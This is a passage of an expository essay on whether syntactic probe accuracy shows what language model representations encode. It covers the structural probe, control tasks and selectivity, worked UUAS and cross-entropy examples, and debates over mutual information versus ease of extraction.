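# Whether the accuracy of a syntactic probe measures what a language model's representations encode

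## What a syntactic probe is and what its score is taken to show

A syntactic probe is a small supervised model that researchers train to predict the grammatical structure of a sentence from the vectors inside a language model. The language model stays fixed while the probe trains. If the probe then predicts the structure of unseen sentences well, researchers usually conclude that the language model's vectors encode syntax. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) traces the general method to 2015, when two groups trained classifiers on word vectors to predict grammatical and semantic properties. Researchers have since applied it to a great many models. The method is appealing because it relates a neural network's unlabelled numbers to categories that linguists already have. It is harder to say how much one can infer from a probe's score, because several things besides the language model contribute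 to it.

### Vectors and trees

A language model is a neural network trained to predict words from the words around them. Each layer of the model computes a new vector, a list of several hundred numbers or more, for every word in a sentence. Older word embeddings assigned one fixed vector to each word type, so *bear* had the same vector in a sentence about animals and in a sentence about burdens. ELMo and BERT, the two models at the centre of early probing work, produce vectors that depend on the whole sentence. *Integrating Linguistic Theory and Neural Language Models* (2022) explains that ELMo runs recurrent networks over the sentence in each direction, whereas BERT processes all the words at once and is trained to fill in masked words. A representation, or contextual embedding, is the vector that such a model computes for one word in its sentence at one layer.

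Syntax concerns how words combine into phrases and sentences. *Schrödinger's Tree* (Kulmizev and Nivre, 2021) gives a classic example showing that syntax involves more than word order. The sentence *she saw the man with the telescope* has two readings, which differ in what *with the telescope* attaches to. A dependency tree records such attachments. Every word except one, the root, attaches to exactly one other word, its head. *Finding Syntax with Structural Probes*, a blog post that accompanied the first structural probe, uses the example *The chef who went to the store was out of food*. *Store* and *was* are adjacent in the sentence but four edges apart in the tree. *Chef* and *was* are directly connected in the tree, which fits the meaning, since the chef has no food.

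A treebank is a corpus of sentences with such trees attached. Much of the work on English uses the Penn Treebank, whose *Wall Street Journal* section has phrase-structure annotation that researchers convert into dependency trees. The Universal Dependencies project provides treebanks for many languages under one annotation scheme.

A probe is a supervised model that researchers train to predict a property from fixed representations. For a syntactic probe, the property is all or part of a sentence's syntax tree, and a treebank supplies the correct answers. Parsers also predict trees, and in *A Tale of a Probe and a Parser*, Hall Maudslay, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) found little agreement on what distinguishes a probe from a parser. The main distinction they could find was intent. People build parsers to get the best possible trees, whereas they build probes to find out what is readily available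 in the representations, so they usually keep probes small.

### The structural probe

Many early probes predicted a label for a single word, such as its part of speech. In *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations*, Hewitt and Manning (2019) tested whether the vectors of a sentence represent its entire syntax tree. Trees are discrete and vectors are continuous, but distance can be defined for both. The distance between two words in a tree is the number of edges on the path between them. The distances between all pairs of words determine the tree, because two words are connected by an edge exactly when their distance is 1.

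Nobody would expect the plain distance between two word vectors to equal their distance in the tree, since the vectors also have to hold information about meaning and much else. Hewitt and Manning therefore look for a linear map that picks out the syntactic part of the space, if there is one. Let hᵢ and hⱼ be the representations of words i and j, each with m numbers, and let B be a matrix with k rows and m columns. The probe subtracts one vector from the other, multiplies the difference by B and takes the squared length of the result:

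d_B(i, j)² = (hᵢ − hⱼ)ᵀ BᵀB (hᵢ − hⱼ)

The entries of B are the only parameters. For BERT-large, where m is 1024, a square B has just over a million of them. Training adjusts B so that the squared distances come as close as possible to the tree distances d_T, over all pairs of words in all training sentences:

minimise over B: Σₛ (1/|s|²) Σᵢⱼ | d_T(i, j) − d_B(i, j)² |

Here |s| is the number of words in sentence s. A 40-word sentence has far more word pairs than a 10-word one, so dividing by |s|² keeps long sentences from dominating the sum.

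Hewitt and Manning squared the distance in the formula because this worked better in practice, but there is also a geometric reason to do so. If every edge of a tree is a step of length 1 at right angles to every other edge, then by Pythagoras' theorem two words with three edges between them are √3 apart. Their squared distance is 3, which is the tree distance. Squared distances can therefore reproduce any tree exactly if the space has enough dimensions. Unsquared distances cannot do so when a word has three neighbours.

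For a new sentence, the trained probe predicts the distance between each pair of words, and these predictions are never exact whole numbers. The predicted tree is the minimum spanning tree, which connects every word without forming a loop and has the smallest possible total distance. Prim's algorithm finds it by starting from any word and repeatedly adding the shortest link between a word in the tree and a word outside it.

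The resulting edges are undirected, so they do not indicate which of two words is the head. To determine this, Hewitt and Manning trained another probe of the same kind, in which the squared length of Bhᵢ approximates the depth of word i below the root. The distance probe has received most of the attention since.

### A sentence worked by hand

In *The nurse opened a window*, the verb *opened* is the root, *nurse* and *window* attach to it, *The* attaches to *nurse*, and *a* attaches to *window*. These four attachments are the edges of the tree. In the table below, the first number in each cell is the true tree distance and the second is a squared distance that a probe might predict. The predictions are invented for illustration.

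| | The | nurse | opened | a | window |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **The** | – | 1 / 0.9 | 2 / 2.1 | 4 / 3.2 | 3 / 3.4 |
| **nurse** | | – | 1 / 1.1 | 3 / 2.4 | 2 / 2.5 |
| **opened** | | | – | 2 / 1.3 | 1 / 1.6 |
| **a** | | | | – | 1 / 0.8 |
| **window** | | | | | – |

The ten errors add up to 4.1. The sum in the loss counts each pair in both orders, so the sentence contributes 8.2/25, or about 0.33.

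A tree can be recovered by starting at *The* and repeatedly adding the word closest to any word already in the tree. The first word added is *nurse* (0.9 from *The*), followed by *opened* (1.1 from *nurse*). Next, *a* joins through *opened* (1.3), which is closer to *a* than to *window* (1.6). Finally, *window* joins through *a* (0.8). The recovered edges are The–nurse, nurse–opened, opened–a and a–window.

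The undirected unlabelled attachment score (UUAS) is the share of the correct tree's edges that the prediction recovers, ignoring direction and label. Three of the four edges are right, so the UUAS is 75%. The unlabelled attachment score (UAS), a stricter measure from ordinary parsing, is the share of words attached to the correct head. If we make *opened* the root of the recovered tree and direct the edges away from it, the head of *a* is *opened* and the head of *window* is *a*, and both are wrong. *The* and *nurse* have the correct heads and the root is correct, so three of the five words are right and the UAS is 60%.

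DSpr, the distance Spearman correlation, compares the predicted distances with the true ones directly, without using the recovered tree. For each word, it measures how closely the order of the other words by predicted distance matches their order by true distance. In order of true distance from *The*, the other words are *nurse*, *opened*, *window*, *a*. The predicted order swaps the last two, which gives a rank correlation of 0.8. Hewitt and Manning average these correlations over sentences of the same length, and then over lengths from 5 to 50 words.

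Linking every word to the next also produces the tree with the wrong edge, so a rule that uses no information about English syntax scores 75% on this sentence too.

### What Hewitt and Manning found

Hewitt and Manning trained their probes on the Penn Treebank and tried every layer of ELMo, BERT-base and BERT-large. The best layers scored as follows on the test set.

| Model and layer | UUAS (%) | DSpr |
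|---|---|---|
| ELMo, layer 1 | 77.0 | 0.83 |
| BERT-base, layer 7 | 79.8 | 0.85 |
| BERT-large, layer 15 | 82.5 | 0.86 |
| BERT-large, layer 16 | 81.7 | 0.87 |

The highest-scoring baseline, which used vectors from a network layer with random weights, reached a UUAS of 59.8. The depth probe on layer 16 of BERT-large correctly identified the root of 90.1% of sentences. Hewitt and Manning also varied k, the number of dimensions into which B maps the vectors, and found that accuracy stopped rising at about 64 or 128. The probe therefore needs only a small part of the original vector space, which has 768 or 1024 dimensions.

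They took these results as evidence that the vector geometry of deep models implicitly contains entire syntax trees. They qualified the claim, writing that a deep neural network would almost certainly parse better than their linear map and that they had tested one strict hypothesis, that syntactic distance is a global property of the vector space.

Later papers have often dropped the qualifications. In *Do Syntactic Probes Probe Syntax?*, Hall Maudslay and Cotterell (2021) collected examples of how others cite this literature. In one, Soulos and colleagues (2020) credit Hewitt and Manning with finding "impressive degrees of syntactic structure in Transformer encodings" (BERT is a type of Transformer). Hall Maudslay and Cotterell point out that the original paper was more reserved. *Probing Syntax in Large Language Models* (2025) still cites Hewitt and Manning, among others, for the claim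 that the activations of language models "explicitly represent" syntactic structures, but it then raises the possibility that probes depend on heuristic or statistical factors instead of abstract syntax.

Researchers still use structural probes on models newer than ELMo and BERT. Vigneaux, Kennedy and colleagues (2026), in *Representation of syntax in LLMs through the lens of linear distance*, trained them on five models of up to six billion parameters and found that accuracy varies widely between grammatical relations, which a single UUAS figure conceals. *Probing LLMs for Syntactic Structure Beyond Universal Dependencies* (2026) reports 13 probes with a UUAS between 0.56 and 0.67 on an English treebank and calls this "substantial recovery of dependency structure". Its main findings rest on contrasts within each probe, so they depend little on whether the recovery is substantial. Still,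 the range includes the 0.598 that Hewitt and Manning obtained with random weights. A direct comparison would be unsafe because the treebanks differ, but a UUAS of 0.6 clearly cannot be judged high or low without a baseline.

### The inference and its rivals

A high probe score is taken to show that the representation encodes syntax. *Analyzing Individual Neurons in Pre-trained Language Models* (2020) states the assumption behind the whole approach, which is that if a simple linear model can predict a linguistic property, the representations implicitly encode it. Kulmizev and Nivre, in their formal description of probing, say that high accuracy on held-out text justifies the statement that the property is decodable from the vectors, "i.e." that the model learns it. The "i.e." treats being decodable and being learned as the same thing. Belinkov writes probing performance as a function of the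 probe, the language model, the language model's training data and the probe's annotated data. A high score can come from any of these, so the inference has at least four rival explanations.

One explanation for a high score is that the probe learnt the task. It trains on thousands of sentences with their correct trees, just as a parser does. A probe with enough capacity, meaning that it can learn a rich enough set of input-output mappings, could work out how to parse from any vectors that keep the words apart. The score would then reflect the probe and the treebank. Hewitt and Manning tested for this by giving their probe ELMo's context-free word vectors. It reached a UUAS of only 26.8, and they concluded that it cannot simply learn to parse on top of any informative representation. The test was not severe, because those vectors lack word order as well as context, and it covered only their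 linear probe. Larger probes need their own check, and control tasks, which pair words with random labels, are one attempt to provide it.

A probe that learns very little may still gain accuracy from the words alone. English *the* nearly always attaches to a noun on its right, and an auxiliary such as *has* to a verb, so a vector that identifies only its word and position already narrows down the possible edges. The representation then holds information that predicts the tree, but that information was already in the input embeddings, before the first layer combined the words' vectors. It is therefore no evidence that the model computes sentence structure.

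The test sentences may also allow shortcuts. English dependency trees contain many edges between adjacent words, so linking each word to the next recovers 48.9% of the edges in the Penn Treebank test set. Short sentences have few possible undirected, unlabelled trees. Hall Maudslay and Cotterell note that n words permit n^(n−2) of them, which is 125 for five words, and some are much more common than others. Giving each edge a direction and one of 36 labels raises the number for five words above a billion. A probe could also rely on meaning, because grammatically related words in ordinary text tend to be related in sense. It could link *opened* and *window*, for example, because people open windows. When Hall Maudslay and Cotterell replaced content words with invented ones, the scores fell for every model they tried.

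Finally, the score may reflect the experimental setup. Hall Maudslay and colleagues kept the representations and the matrix B the same but replaced the structural probe's loss with a parser's. UUAS in English rose by 11.1 points, while DSpr fell. The score also depends on which trees count as correct. Linguists disagree about which word is the head in a phrase like *in Paris*, and Kulmizev and Nivre describe an earlier experiment that compared two annotation schemes, one favouring content words as heads and the other function words. Scores hardly differed on some treebanks, but on others the same models appeared to fit one scheme much better. The scheme, the probe and details such as word segmentation all influenced the outcome, so a better fit to one scheme doesn't by itself show that the model encodes that scheme's trees.

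These explanations are compatible with one another and with the representation also encoding syntax. All of them may contribute to a UUAS of 82.5.

### Three claims in the word "encodes"

Belinkov observes that researchers take good probing performance to indicate the quality, readability or extractability of information, often without defining these terms. The claim that a representation encodes syntax may therefore mean any of three things, each of which needs different evidence.

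The weakest claim based on a probe's score is that a sentence's vectors contain the information needed to determine its tree, given unlimited means of processing them. Information theory expresses this as mutual information, the amount by which knowing the vectors reduces uncertainty about the tree. For syntax, the claim is almost empty. *Conditional probing* (2021) uses the fact that a deterministic transformation preserves mutual information if it never maps two different inputs to the same output. So if a language model turns different sentences into different vectors, the vectors hold as much information about the tree as the sentence did, and the same is true of a network with random weights.

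The claim that the information is easy to extract is more interesting. A text in cipher contains everything that the plain text contains, but a reader without the key cannot use it. *Conditional probing* builds on a theory of usable information, which measures how accessible a property is to a given family of functions, so any claim of this type is relative to the family. Hewitt and Manning's hypothesis is a narrow claim of this type, that a linear map exists under which squared distances match tree distances. *Finding Syntax with Structural Probes* acknowledges that probes in general answer only the "proxy question" of whether a model encodes something in a manner that the probe can extract. A low score would therefore not prove that syntax is absent, since the tree might be present in a form that no linear map can extract.

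A probe score cannot by itself establish the strongest claim, that the model uses the information when it predicts words. The probe is trained separately from the language model, and the model's predictions are not used to calculate the score. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) reports experiments on tasks designed so that a particular linguistic property could not help a model solve them. Probes still recovered the property from the models' representations. Millière (2024), in *Language Models as Models of Language*, cites further evidence from Elazar and colleagues (2021), who removed information about linguistic features, such as parts of speech, from a model's activations and measured how much its predictions worsened. Features that a probe could decode accurately did not always matter much to those predictions.

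A structural probe tests how easily syntactic trees can be extracted from BERT's vectors. Concluding from its success that BERT "knows" syntax comes close to claiming that the model uses those trees. The four rival explanations bear on the claim about extraction. An experimenter who ruled out all four would have good grounds for thinking that a simple function can read trees off the vectors, but would still have to intervene on the model, or at least examine its predictions, to find out whether the model uses them.

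## Control tasks: how much a probe can learn by itself

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to estimate how much of a probe's accuracy could come from its own learning. They train the probe twice on the same vectors, once with the correct linguistic labels and once with random ones, which is the control task. The random labels have nothing to do with grammar, so a probe that predicts them well must have memorised them.

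Memorisation is a worry because it can also make a probe accurate on real linguistic tasks. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) gives the example of a probe that learns to map the vector for *walk* to the tag "verb". Such a probe would often be right, but only because it had learnt a fact about one word. We could learn nothing from its accuracy about how the language model represents the word's role in a sentence.

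### Building the random labels

A word type is a distinct word, such as *window*, and a token is one occurrence of it in a text. For part-of-speech tagging, Hewitt and Liang draw one of 45 tags at random for each word type and give that tag to all its tokens. *Window* might be tagged as a preposition in every sentence, and *opened* as a plural noun. The probability of drawing a tag is proportional to its frequency in the treebank.

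Dependency edges need a different design because the probe picks the position of each word's head, and the number of possible positions depends on the length of the sentence. Hewitt and Liang therefore give each word type one of three attachment rules, with equal probability: attach to itself, to the first word of the sentence, or to the last word. Suppose *the* attaches to the last word, *nurse* and *a* attach to themselves, and *opened* and *window* attach to the first word. In *The nurse opened a window*, the correct answers are then The–window, nurse–nurse, opened–The, a–a and window–The. These attachments don't form a tree, but they don't have to, because the probes in this experiment choose each head separately.

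Hewitt and Liang describe the labels as having both randomness and structure. Randomness means that the label of one word type gives no clue to the label of any other. *Window* and *door* are similar in meaning and grammar, but learning the label of *window* does not help a probe predict the label of *door*. With no general rule to learn, the probe has to identify the word type from each vector and memorise that type's label. Structure means that a word type keeps its label in every sentence, so what the probe memorises in training remains correct in the test sentences. In earlier experiments by Zhang and colleagues (2017), every example had its own random label, so a network could memorise the labels, but this would not help it label new examples.

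### The ceiling on control accuracy

Even a perfect memoriser makes mistakes, because some words in the test sentences never occurred in training. Let s be the share of test tokens whose word types did occur in training. The memoriser labels all of these correctly. The labels of the remaining tokens are independent of everything it has seen, so it can only guess, and we can write c for the accuracy of its best guess. The highest accuracy it can expect is

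s + (1 − s)c

Suppose that 96% of test tokens are familiar and that the most common tag covers 13% of tokens. The ceiling for the tagging control is then 0.96 + 0.04 × 0.13, or about 96.5%. For the edge control, a guess among three equally likely rules is right about a third of the time, so the ceiling is 97.3%.

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) point out in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* that a lookup table with no learned parameters is optimal for the tagging control, so it reaches this ceiling. The table returns the training label for any word seen in training and the most common label for any other word.

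Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the linguistic task minus its accuracy on the control task. In the example above, a probe that tagged 97% of words correctly and could memorise perfectly would have a selectivity of 0.5 points. Memorisation alone could account for nearly all of its tagging accuracy.

### What the experiments on ELMo found

Hewitt and Liang ran their main experiments on the first contextual layer of ELMo. They trained the probes on the Penn Treebank's 39,832 training sentences and measured accuracy on its development set.

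They compared simple probes with multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), which are small neural networks with one or more hidden layers. For tagging, the simple probe is linear: it multiplies a word's vector by a matrix to get a score for each tag. For edges, it is bilinear: it scores each word j as the possible head of word i by computing hⱼᵀAhᵢ, where A is a learned matrix, and picks the word with the highest score. The MLPs can combine features of the vectors nonlinearly, which gives them more capacity. By default, their hidden layers had 1,000 units. Accuracies are in per cent.

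| Probe | Tagging | Control | Selectivity | Edges | Control | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 | – | – | – |
| Bilinear | – | – | – | 89.0 | 82.4 | 6.6 |
| MLP, one hidden layer | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 | 92.3 | 93.0 | −0.7 |
| MLP, two hidden layers | 97.3 | 93.2 | 4.2 | 93.9 | 92.0 | 1.9 |

The one-layer MLP is only 0.1 points more accurate than the linear probe on tagging, but it is 21.6 points better at memorising random tags. Hewitt and Liang suggest that its small advantage on tagging may come from its greater capacity. The linear probe also memorises, giving the right random tag to 71.2% of tokens.

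On edges, the one-layer MLP scores 3.3 points higher than the bilinear probe, and it predicts the random attachments slightly better than the real ones. The paper's text gives the bilinear probe a selectivity of 16.7 here, but its results table lists that value for a version trained with dropout, a regularisation method. Without dropout, the bilinear probe's selectivity is 7.3 points higher than the one-layer MLP's, not 17.4.

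The selectivities for tagging and for edges are not comparable, because the edge control has only three rules, whereas the tagging control has 45 labels. A probe that has memorised nothing can get about a third of the answers right on the edge control. The figures also don't apply to the structural probe, which Hewitt and Liang did not test. That probe predicts distances between words instead of choosing heads.

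### Making probes less able to memorise

If a probe has more capacity than it needs, restricting it should not lower its accuracy on the real task by much. Hewitt and Liang tried five restrictions: smaller hidden layers (or lower-rank matrices), fewer training sentences, weight decay, dropout and early stopping.

Smaller hidden layers worked well for tagging. With only 10 hidden units (the paper's running text gives 45), the one-layer MLP still had an accuracy of 97.2%, while its control accuracy fell from 92.8% to 80.6%, so its selectivity rose from 4.5 to 16.6. Weight decay, which penalises large parameter values, was more useful for edges. It raised the one-layer MLP's selectivity from −0.7 to 6.2 and lowered its accuracy by 1.8 points.

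Training on 4,000 or 400 sentences also raised selectivity for tagging, but for edges it lowered accuracy too much. Hewitt and Liang think the tagging result suggests that a probe needs fewer examples to learn the linguistic task than the control task. But part of the increase in selectivity would occur even with a perfect memoriser, because a smaller training set contains fewer word types, which lowers s and therefore the maximum control accuracy.

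Dropout randomly switches off some of a network's inputs or units during training. It was the most popular way to regularise probes, but at a rate of 0.4 it slightly lowered the selectivity of both MLPs on tagging. On edges, it raised the one-layer MLP's selectivity only from −0.7 to 0.7 and lowered the two-layer MLP's from 1.9 to 1.3. Early stopping made little difference on tagging but helped the MLPs somewhat on edges.

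Most regularisation is meant to narrow the gap between training accuracy and accuracy on new data. Memorising word types need not create such a gap, because most test words also occur in training with the same labels. A probe can therefore generalise well by the usual standard even when its accuracy comes from memorisation.

Dropout generally worked poorly, but it raised the bilinear probe's selectivity from 6.6 to 16.7 and its accuracy from 89.0% to 90.4%. The setting Hewitt and Liang picked by hand for this probe reached a selectivity of only 7.9, although they state that their hand-picked settings gave considerably higher selectivity than dropout in all cases.

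After tuning, the restricted two-layer MLP still predicted 92.8% of edges correctly, compared with 91.0% for the bilinear probe. Hewitt and Liang infer that ELMo encodes some syntactic information that a bilinear function cannot extract. They may be right, but the tuned MLP reached 89.8% on the control task, 6.7 points more than the tuned bilinear probe, so its greater ability to memorize could also explain the difference.

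### Comparing layers of ELMo

Several earlier studies had found that probes tag parts of speech more accurately from ELMo's first contextual layer than from its second. Hewitt and Liang repeated the comparison and added selectivity. In the table below, the control accuracies come from subtracting the reported selectivity from the reported accuracy. (The first-layer results for edges come from a separate table in the paper and differ slightly from those above.)

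| Task and probe | Layer 1 accuracy | Control | Selectivity | Layer 2 accuracy | Control | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tagging, linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 | 96.6 | 65.2 | 31.4 |
| Tagging, one-layer MLP | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 | 97.0 | 88.2 | 8.8 |
| Edges, bilinear | 89.7 | 83.0 | 6.7 | 84.5 | 78.3 | 6.2 |
| Edges, one-layer MLP | 92.5 | 93.5 | −1.0 | 89.5 | 88.1 | 1.4 |

For tagging, the linear probe is more accurate on layer 1 but more selective on layer 2. Its accuracy is 0.6 points lower on layer 2 than on layer 1, while its control task accuracy is 6.0 points lower. Hewitt and Liang suggest that words may be easier to identify from layer 1's vectors because that layer is closer to the input embeddings, and knowing the word helps a great deal with tagging. A probe on layer 2 has less access to the word's identity, so to tag almost as well it must rely more on other information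 in the vector.

They also report that probes are always more selective on layer 2, but in their figures the bilinear edge probe is slightly more selective on layer 1. Its accuracy on real edges falls by 5.2 points from layer 1 to layer 2, while its control accuracy falls by only 4.7, so poorer access to word identity can't fully explain why it does worse on layer 2.

The linear probe tagged 96.3% of words correctly from the vectors of an encoder with random weights, almost as many as from layer 2 of ELMo. The probe's selectivity was 20.6 on the random encoder and 31.4 on layer 2, which suggests that it reached similar accuracies by different means. Accuracy alone would have suggested that layer 2 had learnt hardly anything about parts of speech.

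Control accuracy measures how well a probe can memorise when memorising is the only option. Real tags follow patterns, so a probe that could memorise every word may still learn the patterns instead. The reversal shows that word identity is easier to use in layer 1, but it doesn't show that the probe trained on real tags used it. Hewitt and Liang present their explanation as a hypothesis.

### Do random word labels test the right ability?

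Pimentel and colleagues agree that probing needs controls, but they object to this one. In real text, only context shows whether *love* is a noun or a verb, but the control task gives the word the same label everywhere. They argue that removing this ambiguity and assigning labels at random may leave a fairly trivial task that doesn't look like natural language.

The triviality is partly intended, since memorisation is supposed to be the control task's only solution, but the objection does bring out a limitation. Besides memorising words, a probe might learn from a treebank that a determiner usually attaches to the next noun, or that a word between *to* and a direct object is probably a verb. The control task can't detect a probe's ability to learn such context-dependent rules, because its random labels ignore context. This matters little for a linear probe that sees one vector at a time,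 but much more for a parser whose own layers combine information across the sentence. Low control accuracy would not show that such a parser had learnt little syntax from its training data.

Pimentel and colleagues also ask why researchers should penalise memorisation. Knowing a language involves a lot of memorisation, such as learning words, and a researcher who chooses probes for their selectivity will choose ones that memorise poorly. One possible answer is that the control task tests how much the probe memorises, while the researcher wants to know what the language model has learned. If the probe has to learn for itself that *window* is a noun, it adds information that the researcher wanted to find in the vector.

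The two papers also interpret probes' errors differently, because they disagree about what probes are for. Hewitt and Liang trained ten linear probes and ten one-layer MLPs on tagging. The MLPs were better at telling adjectives from nouns, but they often tagged singular names ending in *-s*, such as *Systems* in *Environmental Systems Co.*, as plural proper nouns. Hewitt and Liang hypothesize that the MLP picks up signs of plurality and signs of being a name separately, then combines them to make a distinction that the representation does not. Pimentel and colleagues reply that the more complex probe makes fewer errors overall, so a researcher who uses it is less likely to misjudge what the representation contains. They define probing as estimating mutual information, and on that definition the most accurate probe is always the best one, whatever type of error it makes.

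### Control accuracy also depends on the representation

Attributing the memorization to the probe assumes that control accuracy depends only on the probe. Hewitt and Liang encourage this reading when they write that control tasks can only be learned by the probe itself. If it were right, a probe should do equally well on the control task whatever vectors it received. Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022) tested this in *Probing via Prompting*, using the 117-million-parameter version of GPT-2, a Transformer language model.

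Li and colleagues compared a prompting method with two probes, logistic regression (a linear probe) and an MLP. The prompting method learns a prefix of artificial input vectors that gets GPT-2 itself to produce the correct label, so it needs no separate classifier. They applied all three methods to the trained GPT-2 and to a copy with randomly reset parameters, using both real part-of-speech tags and control labels that give each word type one random tag.

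| Model | Method | Tagging | Control | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained GPT-2 | Prompting | 94.28 | 74.48 | 19.80 |
| Trained GPT-2 | MLP | 94.01 | 69.58 | 24.43 |
| Trained GPT-2 | Logistic regression | 89.56 | 48.75 | 40.81 |
| Random GPT-2 | Prompting | 13.14 | 7.66 | 5.48 |
| Random GPT-2 | MLP | 47.89 | 45.71 | 2.18 |
| Random GPT-2 | Logistic regression | 38.84 | 35.76 | 3.08 |

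Control accuracy fell for every method when the model's parameters were random, and for prompting it fell almost to 6.58%, the accuracy of always guessing the most common label. Prompting had the lowest selectivity on the trained model, which would make it the method most able to learn by itself, but on the random model it learnt far less than the other two methods. Li and colleagues conclude that control accuracy depends on the representation as well as on the probe.

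This refutes the strong reading of control tasks, but Hewitt and Liang had already assumed the weaker one. They explained the difference between ELMo's layers by arguing that one layer makes memorisation easier than the other. Their random encoder also shows that control accuracy depends on the representation, though in the opposite direction to GPT-2. The linear probe's control accuracy was 75.7% on the random encoder and 71.2% on ELMo's first layer. The random encoder received ELMo's trained word embeddings as input, whereas Li and colleagues reset all of GPT-2's parameters, which may explain why word identity remained easy to read only in ELMo's case.

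Control accuracy therefore measures how easily a given probe can memorise word types from a given set of vectors. On the random GPT-2, the MLP tags 47.89% of words correctly and gets 45.71% of the random tags right, so most of its tagging accuracy could come from memorisation.

### When memorising is easier than the real task

Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026) encountered a different problem in *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, where they trained linear probes on two Pythia language models, with 410 million and one billion parameters, at 19 points in training. Two of their tasks concern the dependency tree directly. In one, the probe predicts the distance and direction of a word's head, as one of nine categories. In the other, it predicts the word's depth below the root, as one of twelve. Selectivity was negative for both tasks, in both models,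 at all 19 points.

Wang and colleagues explain this by noting that the control label depends only on the word type, which a linear probe can easily read from the vector, while the true label depends largely on the rest of the sentence. The word *the* may be two edges below the root in a short sentence and six below it in a long one, so its true depth is harder to predict than a random label that never changes.

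Vectors can contain information about the tree even when selectivity is negative. In these experiments selectivity rose steadily as the language models trained, even while it stayed below zero. The control scores changed very little compared with the real ones, so the rise came mostly from better prediction of length and depth. The near-zero selectivities for ELMo's dependency edges may have a similar cause. Syntactic tasks that depend heavily on context will tend to get low selectivity, and memorising words helps least on these tasks.

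The reverse happened in another group of tasks in the same study, where the probes predict statistics of short word sequences, such as how probable a word is after the one before it. Wang and colleagues chose test data with no sequences that had occurred in training, so s in the ceiling is zero and a probe gains nothing by memorising. The control probes did worse than a constant guess at the average would have done, which gave them negative scores. Subtracting these scores made selectivity higher than the real probe's own score.

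### Reading a selectivity score

Selectivity is most useful for choosing between probes on the same task and the same vectors. The linear probe and the MLP tag ELMo's first layer about equally well, but the linear probe is much worse at memorising, so its score is less likely to come from the probe having learnt the words. Li and colleagues' result limits what this comparison shows, but the comparison is still useful because a researcher who probes GPT-2 by prompting needs to know that the method can memorise many word types with the trained model's help.

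Low selectivity is a reason for further checks, such as measuring how accurately memorisation alone can predict the real labels. Wang and colleagues did this for a probe that predicts whether the next verb is singular or plural. They used a lookup table that took only the last word before the verb and returned the label most often paired with that word in training. The table was right 84.7% of the time, compared with 66.9% for always guessing the more common label and about 93% for the probe. This check measures how much accuracy memorised words can provide on the real labels, which a control task with random labels can't measure.

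High selectivity is easier to misread, because it can arise even when no layer of the model has used context. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, takes high selectivity to indicate that the representation genuinely encodes the property. Suppose, however, that a model's input embeddings, which come before any layer has used context, place nouns in one region and verbs in another. A linear probe could tag most words by region without memorising them one by one, and it might do badly on random tags, so its selectivity would be high. This is a practical concern, because Hewitt and Liang measured a selectivity of 20.6 on their random encoder, which had learnt nothing about how to use context. Detecting the problem requires a comparison with simpler representations, which a control task doesn't provide.

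How an experimenter randomised the labels also matters, because recent papers use "selectivity" for different measures. *Refit the Probe* (2026) swaps whole sequences of labels between inputs, so a symbol no longer has a constant label and memorising symbols doesn't help. On one task, control accuracy stayed between 49.8% and 50.2%, where the baseline was 50%. Selectivity is then roughly accuracy above the baseline, and it barely measures the probe's capacity to memorise. *Type and Complexity Signals in Multilingual Question Representations* (2025) also shuffles labels, but divides the difference between task and control accuracy by the control accuracy. By that formula, the linear probe on ELMo would score 0.37 instead of 26.0.

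Other changes adapt the control to a different shortcut. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) studies the internal states of a model as it reasons step by step. The outcome its probes predict is more common at early steps than at late ones, so a probe could do well by recognising the position. The control therefore fixes a label for each position instead of each word type. A syntactic probe could also exploit position, for example by attaching every word to its neighbour, and Hewitt and Liang's random word labels would not reveal this.

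## Whether to measure information or ease of extraction

Selectivity is meant to separate a probe that finds syntax in a representation from one that learns the task by itself. Pimentel and colleagues deny this distinction. They define probing as estimating mutual information, so they favour the best-performing probe, however complex. But under their definition, BERT's vectors are no more informative about syntax than the sentence itself. Much of the later work on probing measures is an attempt to find something more useful to estimate.

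### Mutual information and the best probe

Let T be the property, such as a word's part-of-speech tag, and R the word's representation. The entropy H(T) is the average uncertainty about the tag before one sees the vector. A choice between two equally likely tags has an entropy of 1 bit. The conditional entropy H(T | R) is the uncertainty that remains after one sees the vector, and mutual information is the difference:

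I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R)

The tag frequencies in a treebank give an estimate of H(T). H(T | R) is harder, because it depends on the true probability p of each tag given each vector, which nobody knows. A probe supplies its own probabilities q instead. Its cross-entropy, H_q(T | R), is the average of −log₂ q over the correct tags, and it relates to the true value as follows:

H_q(T | R) = H(T | R) + KL(p ‖ q)

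The last term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the probe's probabilities are from the true ones. It is never negative, so the cross-entropy is never lower than H(T | R), and therefore

I(T; R) ≥ H(T) − H_q(T | R)

Apart from sampling error in the test data, a probe can underestimate the information in a representation but cannot overestimate it, so the probe with the lowest cross-entropy gives the closest estimate.

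Suppose that *love* is a noun in half of its occurrences and a verb in the other half, so that H(T) is 1 bit, and that the representation takes only two values. The word is a noun 90% of the time when the representation takes the first value, and a verb 90% of the time when it takes the second. H(T | R) is then 0.469 bits and the mutual information is 0.531 bits. The three probes below have all learnt which tag is likelier for each value, but they assign different probabilities to that tag.

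| Probability of likelier tag | Accuracy | Cross-entropy (bits) | Estimated information (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 90% | 0.637 | 0.363 |
| 0.85 | 90% | 0.485 | 0.515 |
| 0.99 | 90% | 0.677 | 0.323 |

The first cross-entropy, for example, is −0.9 log₂ 0.7 − 0.1 log₂ 0.3. All three probes are equally accurate, but the second gives by far the best estimate. The third is overconfident, and its loss is 6.6 bits on each of the one in ten words it gets wrong. The "best" probe in this argument is therefore the one with the lowest cross-entropy, which may not be the most accurate.

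On this view, Hewitt and Liang present a false choice when they ask whether the representation encodes structure or the probe has learnt the task. A probe that learns the task from the vectors learns how the tags depend on them. Even if it has memorised that *window* is a noun, it can use this fact on a new sentence only if the vector identifies the word as *window*, and such a vector holds information about the tag.

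### Why the vectors hold no more than the sentence

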